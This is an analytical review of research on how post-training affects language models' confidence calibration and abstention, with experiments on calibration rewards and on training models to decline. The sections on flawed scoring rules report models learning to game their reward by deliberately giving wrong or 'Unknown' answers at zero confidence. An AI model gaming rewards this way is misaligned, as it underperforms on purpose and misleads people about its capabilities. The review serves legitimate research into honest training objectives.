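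Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their released chat versions. The base models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors each, and the chat versions made between 560 and 2,061. ECE rose from at most 0.10 to at least 0.26. Both measures probably did rise, but the size of the increases is doubtful for two reasons. First, the main table shows accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points in every family after post-training, while the breakdown by question set shows it rising in every model listed. Second, if accuracy did fall, that would explain part of the rise in ECE.

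The other problem is that the base models saw worked examples while the chat models saw a chat template. When the team removed the template, high-confidence errors in Llama 3 8B dropped from 637 to 108, compared with 18 in the base model. By this measure, the template accounts for about 85% of the increase in Llama 3 8B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and half in Mistral-7B, although the team concludes that the changed weights explain most of the effect. Without the template, the changed weights still leave the chat models with at least four times as many high-confidence errors as the base models.

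The DPO loss helps explain the sharpening. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. Its slope, −βσ(−βΔ), is negative for every finite Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even if the model has no factual basis for choosing between the replies. But the pull weakens as the gap grows. At βΔ = 4, it is less than 4% of its strength at zero.

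This suggests that the amount of training should matter. Huang and colleagues tested that on Mistral-7B. Between one and eight passes through the preference data, high-confidence errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.39, and accuracy fell by nearly four points. With a version of the loss that caps the gap, eight passes produced 1,559 high-confidence errors, and accuracy did not fall. Because only the loss differed between the two runs, this experiment is much stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of released models. However, it is an extreme case, which the team describes as a stress test.

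### Reinforcement learning pays for the likeliest answer

Right-or-wrong rewards sharpen probabilities for a simpler reason. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model gives A in a share x of its attempts, its expected reward is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which is largest at x = 1. The penalty used in pretraining would be lowest at x = 0.6. A model that fully optimises the reward therefore gives A every time, with a token probability near 100%, and is right 60% of the time.

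Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, but their claim that every optimum puts all its probability on a single written solution is too strong, since a model could earn the same reward by dividing its probability among several correct solutions. Their experiment does show sharpening in Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same question. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, which can lower ECE without reducing the model's confidence in its wrong answers, so they used a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

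These figures concern the size of the confidence score, whereas Li, Du and colleagues (2026) looked at ranking in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three separate models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger teacher model, the second by GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher's probabilities provide a target for every token.

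The confidence score measures how strongly the model favours its top choice for the next token over the other leading candidates. Because the score isn't a probability of being right, it can be used to test whether higher scores go with correct answers, but not to test calibration directly. It was measured before the model wrote anything, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. It was also averaged over each complete solution, and a vote was held among only the 10% of solutions with the highest averages.

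| Model | AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.613 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.580 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.255 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.734 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The accuracies are averages over four benchmarks. MATH500, with 500 problems, gives the steadiest AUROC, because the competition sets are small.

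Reinforcement learning produced the worst ranking before reasoning and the most useful one afterwards. The early score had an AUROC of 0.255, well below chance, so it ranked the problems backwards, although Li and colleagues say that it doesn't reliably separate easy problems from hard ones. Reversing it would give 0.745, slightly better than on-policy distillation. The result makes more sense if we separate confidence about a question from confidence in an answer. Before reasoning, the score depends only on the first token of the solution, which may be a stock opening. The score reflects how an attempt is going only after the model has committed to an approach.

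The drops in accuracy for supervised fine-tuning and distillation are harder to interpret, because discarding nine-tenths of the votes can lower accuracy even when the remaining votes are slightly better than average. A random 10% of the votes would have been a fairer baseline. There is more direct evidence of a problem for the distilled model. On the 2024 AIME, its correct solutions had higher confidence than its wrong ones early on, but lower confidence later.

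### Why the results conflict

Supervised fine-tuning increased the number of high-confidence errors in Tulu 3, but *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) recommends it as the way to restore calibration. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method on the same data from seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy.

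The models' different starting points may explain the conflict. Tulu 3 began with a base model whose high-confidence answers were nearly always right, so fine-tuning had little to correct. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning. It was also trained on its own correct solutions and on examples of judging answers, which an ordinary fine-tuning set may not contain. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence scores before and after supervised fine-tuning, on six models and three datasets, and found that the effect varied widely. Even one more pass through the same data could lower a score's ranking quality by as much as 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

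Results can also conflict because studies measure different signals. On-policy distillation gave Li and colleagues their best ranking before reasoning, but *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that it made models' self-reported confidence too high. The paper's explanation is that the teacher sees information during training that the student won't have when it is used, so the student learns to express the confidence of a better-informed model. Token probabilities, verbal confidence and P(True) come from different pieces of text, so training can change one without changing the others to match.

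Sharper probabilities also make sampling less informative, because the sampled answers disagree less. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, close to chance, in chat models. Much of the information may still be in the token probabilities. In a test on only high-confidence answers, agreement among ten samples scored 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, while token probability scored 0.72. Ten samples give much the same result for answers with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99, but the probabilities themselves still rank the two answers.

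Calibration can improve on average while a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, with 80% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 70%, which is 20 points above its accuracy. After training, it gets 70 right, with 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. The overall gap has shrunk to 17 points, but the model's confidence in its wrong answers has risen from 60% to 80%, and is now only 10 points below its confidence in its right answers, compared with 20 before.

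### What each comparison can isolate

Comparing a base model with its released chat version measures the combined effect of all post-training, usually along with a change of prompt. Comparing neighbouring Tulu 3 checkpoints isolates one stage of training, but each stage has its own data, objective and length, and the comparison can't show which of these caused a change. Moon calls such stage comparisons observational and points out that the four recipes are related. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same post-training, and the preference data come, in effect, from two sources.

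Experiments that start several runs from one model better isolate the effect of the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* also holds the data fixed. Li and colleagues use the same problems for all three models, but two of the models learn from a teacher, so the comparison with reinforcement learning can't separate the effect of the objective from the teacher's influence. Ma and colleagues isolate reinforcement learning in a single model and report results for one small competition set. They do not say which confidence measure that experiment used, so its figures can't be compared directly with token-probability results from other models.

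### Abstention across the same stages

A change in confidence need not change whether a model answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured abstention directly with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, alongside answerable ones. They sorted the datasets into six kinds:

- Questions whose answer nobody knows.
- Questions with a false premise.
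- Questions about events after the model's training, where its information may be out of date.
- Subjective questions.
- Questions whose context lacks a needed detail, such as the dose of a drug prescribed by weight for a dog of unstated weight.
- Questions whose intent is unclear.

For mathematics and science, the team took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question. A Llama 3.1 8B model judged whether each reply abstained, which included expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing information. The judge was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

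The 20 models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. All 20 are now old. No model led on every dataset, and increasing Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed average recall.

The benchmark also covers the Tulu 3 checkpoints, where abstention improved through supervised fine-tuning and DPO for most kinds of question. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Over the same two stages, high-confidence errors on factual questions increased nearly tenfold. Moon found a similar divergence on answerable questions. Multiple-choice overconfidence rose between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while scores under a rule that penalised errors improved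 in all four recipes. So a model can learn from examples or preferences when to decline, even as its token probabilities become less reliable.

Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that training on problems with clear-cut answers makes a model worse at handling questions that have none, so they compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. The models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. The comparison measures the effect of reasoning training as a whole and doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek model, for instance, learned from a stronger model's outputs.

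Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, and results for o1 were mixed. A system prompt that described when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain on more of the questions where they should, without much needless abstention, so at least some of the failures to abstain came from the models' default behaviour.

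The reasoning text expressed uncertainty more often than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a later analysis of the same failure, concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still give definite answers to the unsolvable ones instead of explicitly abstaining.

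## Experiments that train models to state how sure they are

The simplest way to teach a model to state its confidence is to show it examples, as Lin and colleagues did when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers labelled with its own success rates. *SaySelf* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed supervised fine-tuning on success rates with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, according to *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Because that reward scores only how well the confidence matches the outcome, a model can get the maximum by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

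### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by adding a reward for being right. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. A checker compares the answer with the known solution, and the model earns

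- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 20% confidence, the scores are 0.36 and −0.04.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p minus the expected Brier loss:

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does better by choosing the answer more likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so it never does better than an honest attempt.

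Other proper scoring rules can fail this test. Suppose the model gets 1 for a right answer, plus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With p and q both at 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, which is higher. Honest answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above about 0.65. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule passes the test if the reward for a right answer is large enough. For the Brier score, a reward of 1 is just large enough.

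### What RLCR achieved

The proof applies to a model that has fully maximised its reward, and real training may stop well short of that. Damani and colleagues tested what happens in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. The table compares this version with ordinary RLVR and with RLVR plus a classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first model's answer was right. The six unfamiliar datasets cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

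| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The comparison with plain RLVR makes RLCR look better than it should, because the RLVR model was not trained to state a confidence. The team obtained its confidence by adding a sentence to the end of its output and letting it fill in the value. The classifier is a fairer comparison. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, though.

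On HotpotQA, the average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, but an ECE of 0.36. RLCR therefore mainly trained the model to express information already in its token probabilities as a well-calibrated confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR also improved the ranking of answers, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities.

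Another version of RLCR used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers for training. Its accuracy on mathematics was 72.7% and its ECE was 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR. The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10 but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR matched that AUROC when the team first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But accuracy on unfamiliar tasks then dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

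The written analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward did. On HotpotQA, telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, while giving the RLVR model the same analysis prompt lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. If a model gives different answers in separate attempts at a question with one right answer, its average confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 100%. The total was about 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model could still be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

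### Does joint training cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that a shared reward makes accuracy and calibration interfere with each other. Correct solutions tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so making correct solutions more common raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, a calibration reward lowers its average confidence, so the two updates point in opposite directions.

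Their formula for the calibration update holds the model's accuracy fixed, even though training is meant to raise it. A model that states 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, and is right half the time, has an average confidence of 85%, which is 35 points too high. If its accuracy rises to 60%, its average confidence rises to 86%, but the gap shrinks to 26 points and the Brier score improves from 0.325 to 0.262. In a case like this, better accuracy reduces overconfidence, and the proof doesn't establish a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

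Interference could still come from the way training assigns credit. If all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. Under RLCR, an attempt with 10% confidence scores −0.01 and one with 90% confidence scores −0.81. Because RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, training then reinforces every token of the cautious attempt, including its faulty reasoning.

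Ma and colleagues' DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) prevents this by rewarding the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens are rewarded only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for how close the stated confidence is to a target. That target is a weighted average of the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of attempts in the group that were right. If six of eight attempts succeed and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

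The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target. Tan and colleagues object that this penalty is not a proper scoring rule, and the example supports their objection. Three-quarters of the attempts have a target of 0.875, so a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would minimize its average penalty by stating 0.875 every time, although its true success rate is 0.75.

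DCPO nevertheless did well in practice. After training on mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy on five benchmarks with an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR reached 56.5% and 0.139. Plain GRPO scored 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence. RLCR therefore lost about four points of accuracy against the first baseline and about one against the second. Its largest loss was on the 2024 AIME, a test of only 30 problems, where it solved 32.8% and GRPO with stated confidence solved 40.0%.

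The best evidence for separate rewards comes from a version of DCPO with a single shared reward. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258. However, RLCR also uses a shared reward and had an ECE of 0.139, so a shared reward alone doesn't explain the poor calibration.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, keep a joint reward but apply it to partial solutions. Their method, RLCM, works in four steps:

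1. Cut a solution off at several points and make the model answer immediately, several times at each point.
2. Use the share of right answers to estimate how promising the partial solution is at that point.
3. Train a small probe to predict this share from the model's activations.
4. Reward the model for a right final answer, and add a bonus equal to the probe's average confidence at promising points minus its average at unpromising ones.

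The bonus rewards only a gap between the scores of good and bad partial solutions, and the probe's training puts those scores on the right scale. With the same probe throughout, a Brier penalty on the final confidence gave an ECE of 0.317 on the 2025 AIME. Applying the penalty to partial solutions lowered the ECE to 0.171, and replacing the penalty with the bonus lowered it to 0.123. Accuracy stayed between 35.0% and 36.6%. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore came from judging partial solutions, and the rest came from changing the formula.

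In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model to state its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer. They subtract two penalties from the RLCR reward, one for any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and one for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With these penalties, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating less confidence in its answer than its actual chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. This bias may help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but it removes the guarantee that honest reporting maximizes expected reward.

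The table compares each alternative with RLCR on mathematics. The benchmarks differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Alternative and model | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, alternative | ECE, RLCR | ECE, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| RLCM, Qwen-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.1% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 0.189 | 0.091 |
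| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| RL-ARC, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

RLCR lost accuracy in every row, by between 0.6 and 7.4 points. These results all come from teams promoting a rival method, who had less reason to tune RLCR carefully, and Damani and colleagues themselves found a loss of only 0.2 points on mathematics. Still, every result showed a loss, so joint training probably reduces accuracy somewhat. RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy in two of the three models without separating the rewards, which suggests that separation is one remedy among several.

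Part of RLCM's large drop in ECE comes from measuring confidence differently, because the drop compares a probe's output with a number the model wrote. A model trained with plain GRPO had an ECE of 0.130 with the same kind of probe, so only the further drop to 0.091 can be due to the new reward.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Whether models would really learn to answer wrongly on purpose was an open question. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues had tried rewards with this flaw but found no concrete evidence of it on practical datasets. Tan and colleagues did find it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a range of rewards, including the logarithmic one and a version of RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled. Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward for honest answering to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On their modified HotpotQA,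 accuracy depended strongly on the reward:

| Reward | Honest answering beats deliberate failure when p is above | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 0 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two flawed rewards did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, where the model had the most to gain by giving up. Some of its replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Rewards that scored only the model's confidence pushed accuracy below 0.1% on every dataset.

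The size of the effect is hard to predict. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on the easier questions. On BigMath, doubling the Brier penalty made almost no difference. When the team scaled the logarithmic reward's penalty down to about a fifth of its original size, answering honestly was worthwhile for any p above 1/203, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

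### Habitual numbers

A reward gives a model feedback only on the confidences it states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. All three models mostly stated a few high values, even when they were wrong, and fewer than 5% of their responses included a confidence below 0.5.

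Reinforcement learning is slow to break this habit. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular value, u the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all the values the model might state. The update to that value's score is proportional to

π(u − J)

so a rarely used value gets a weak push, however good it is. Imagine a model that states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other one, on questions where 30% is correct. The push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model used the two values equally often.

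When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Training changed how often the model stated each of the few confidence values it tended to use, until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On MinervaMath it solved 39.1% fewer problems than on the easier MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

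This does not always happen. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on the same set of problems and found that RLCR raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.61 to 0.75. But they too found that the confidence values were coarse, with most at the extremes of the scale.

As a remedy, Wang, Luo and colleagues propose CalibSFT, which returns to supervised examples to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones get 0.3, so the average target across all 50 equals the success rate of 0.6.

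The model solves many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. To balance them, the team draws the same number of responses for each target value. They train the model on the stated confidence in every response, but on the reasoning only in correct responses, so that it doesn't learn bad solutions. Across 16 benchmarks, this preparation lowered calibration error and improved ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with comparable accuracy.

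### Hidden thresholds and single claims

Wu and colleagues introduced behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning in December 2025. It builds on the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at a confidence threshold of t. In the training version, as Tan and colleagues explain it, the model states a confidence q, and the trainer scores the answer at every threshold below q and gives 0, the score for abstaining, at every threshold above q. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores.

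The model's expected score is highest when it states q = p, because answering raises the score on average at every threshold below p and lowers it at every threshold above p. A model that overstates q also answers at some thresholds where it expects to lose, and one that understates q abstains at some where it expects to gain.

The reward formula depends on how the thresholds are weighted. If every threshold counts equally, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), so a wrong answer at 90% confidence loses about 1.4. If the weight is 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count more, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², which is the RLCR reward. RLCR can therefore be seen as a test whose confidence threshold is hidden from the model.

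Tan and colleagues prove that no reward built in this way gives a model an incentive to make deliberate errors, provided the weights are never negative. Removing that incentive does not guarantee that training goes well. In one of their experiments, the equal-weight version reached 33.1% accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only training, and it was also less accurate on the harder ones.

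A single confidence score has limited use when an answer makes many claims. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%, and the score doesn't tell the reader which ones to check. Claim-level confidence gives each claim its own score, but training then requires a correctness label for each claim, and the usual checker for mathematics grades only the final answer.

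Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose method Tan and colleagues summarise, attach a confidence to each sentence and apply a logarithmic reward based on whether a judge considers the sentence factually correct. Used alone, this kind of reward is highest for sentences that are obviously true or false, such as truisms marked 100% or falsehoods marked 0%. The trainer therefore also has to reward the model for being informative.

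Another approach is to combine the confidences a model states along the way into one number and score that against whether the final answer is correct. Lee and Lee tested one such method, which they call Behavioral Calibration and credit to Wu and colleagues. With Qwen3-8B, its ECE was close to RLCR's on mathematics (0.17 compared with 0.16) but worse on unfamiliar tasks (0.31 compared with 0.22). Scoring only the final answer may be a weakness here, since a wrong answer doesn't show which claim caused it. The cut-off points in RLCM give more detailed labels, but they measure whether the solution can still succeed, which it sometimes can even after a false step.

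### Whether the number changes the answer

An RLCR model writes its confidence after its answer, and each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the stated confidence cannot influence the answer it describes. Training could still connect the two, because a single reward updates the weights that produce both. But the reward never requires the model to answer differently at 10% confidence than at 90%. In both cases the model gives its most probable answer, and only the confidence it reports afterward changes.

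The alternatives do not bring the two closer together. DCPO stops the confidence reward from acting directly on the answer tokens. In RLCM, a probe produces the confidence score, which never appears in the model's text, although the reward may affect how the model reasons. Wang, Zuo and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty on the 2025 AIME and found that plain GRPO sharply reduced the phrases the model uses to correct itself, while RLCM kept them near their original rate. The count comes from one small test and doesn't show that the corrections improved the answers.

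In two studies, a program outside the model chose between answers by weighting each vote by its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found that this gave better results than a plain majority vote. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found the opposite for RLCR, which had an accuracy of 67.5% with the weighted vote and 68.3% with the plain one, but weighting raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%.

The clearest link between confidence and behaviour appeared in the runs that Tan and colleagues count as failures. When a model replies "Unknown" and states 0%, its uncertainty has determined its answer. This is the same as abstaining under a reward that gives nothing for such a reply and penalises errors. However, the threshold of 0.5 or 0.65 was an unintended result of the formula, and any wrong answer marked 0% would have received the same reward as "Unknown".

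## Experiments that train models to decline

The models that Tan and colleagues trained learned by accident to abstain by replying "Unknown". Other teams have deliberately trained models to decline, either with examples or by giving abstention its own reward.

### Learning from examples

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give the reference answer to every question, including questions whose answers it did not learn in pretraining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that this teaches the model to guess. In their method, the model first answers each training question once, and they check its answer against the reference. They then fine-tune the model on the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

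A model trained this way still answers every question and then says whether it is sure, so someone else has to decide whether to treat "I am unsure" as an abstention. In a variant, the model says it is unsure instead of answering.

The R-Tuning experiments scored models by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and rewards having the right ones near the top, but also rises with accuracy. On two benchmarks, with three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B scored 17 points higher on familiar subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, while LLaMA-7B scored 3.5 points lower on unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a set of factual questions.

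The labels describe only the model that produced them. A larger model may correctly answer questions that a small model gets wrong, so training it on the small model's labels would teach it to express doubt about correct answers. The same problem arises when one model keeps changing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that such labels are specific to the checkpoint that answered the questions. R-Tuning can even make its own labels wrong, because the training example for a missed question contains the right answer. If the model learns that answer, it also learns to say it is unsure of it.

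The labels also depend on the team's rule for counting a question as known. With a single attempt, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time has a 60% chance of counting as known. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning for comparison, sampling 256 answers to each question and using "I don't know" as the target only if every answer was wrong. Under this rule, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time would have about a 92% chance of counting as known.

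### A separate reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because it scores the model's current answers. TruthRL gives a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%.

TruthRL uses GRPO, which compares each response's reward with its group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, and the reward is −1 for anything other than a right answer, the two score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With three reward levels, the abstention scores higher. More generally, an abstention scores above the group's average when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and below it when the reverse is true. The group therefore serves as a rough test of whether the model's chance of being right is above one half.

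Wei and colleagues tested two models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the results without retrieval, averaged over the four sets, as percentages of all questions. The columns for accuracy when answering are calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy when answering | Qwen2.5-7B, right | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy when answering |
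|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 38% | 22.7 | 61.4 | 27% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 37% | 9.8 | 11.3 | 46% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 37% | 28.6 | 70.6 | 29% |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 60% | 18.6 | 12.9 | 59% |

Llama trained with TruthRL gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward. With Qwen, the differences were 10 and 58. R-Tuning did much worse with Llama. The model abstained about as often as with TruthRL, but the answers it gave were no more accurate than before training.

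In some cases, retrieval reduced the loss of right answers that came with cutting errors. With retrieved documents, Llama's errors on CRAG, one of the four sets, fell from 43.5% with prompting alone to 19.4% with TruthRL, while its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The method did worst on MuSiQue, the hardest set. Both models gave more wrong answers than right ones on it, with and without retrieval, so they would have scored higher under TruthRL's own scoring if they had never answered.

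### One policy for every question

A reward for abstaining can also teach a model to treat all questions alike. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) mostly studies a different choice, between a claim that nobody checks and a riskier one that a checker can confirm. For example, a model can call a program correct for a fixed reward, or call it buggy and earn a reward only if it supplies an input on which the program fails. Abstention has the same structure, since "I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward and an answer earns an uncertain one.

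Their abstention experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of its sampled answers to training problems. If it had the same chance on every problem, answering and abstaining would pay equally at a penalty of

0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34

They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this critical value. Before training, it abstained on 2% of held-out problems.

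| Penalty | Multiple of the critical penalty | Confidence threshold | Runs | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | At least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, both runs abstained on every held-out problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training, though a model that chose question by question would have kept answering these. Below the critical penalty, the model made the opposite mistake and answered most of the problems on which its earlier success rate was under the threshold.

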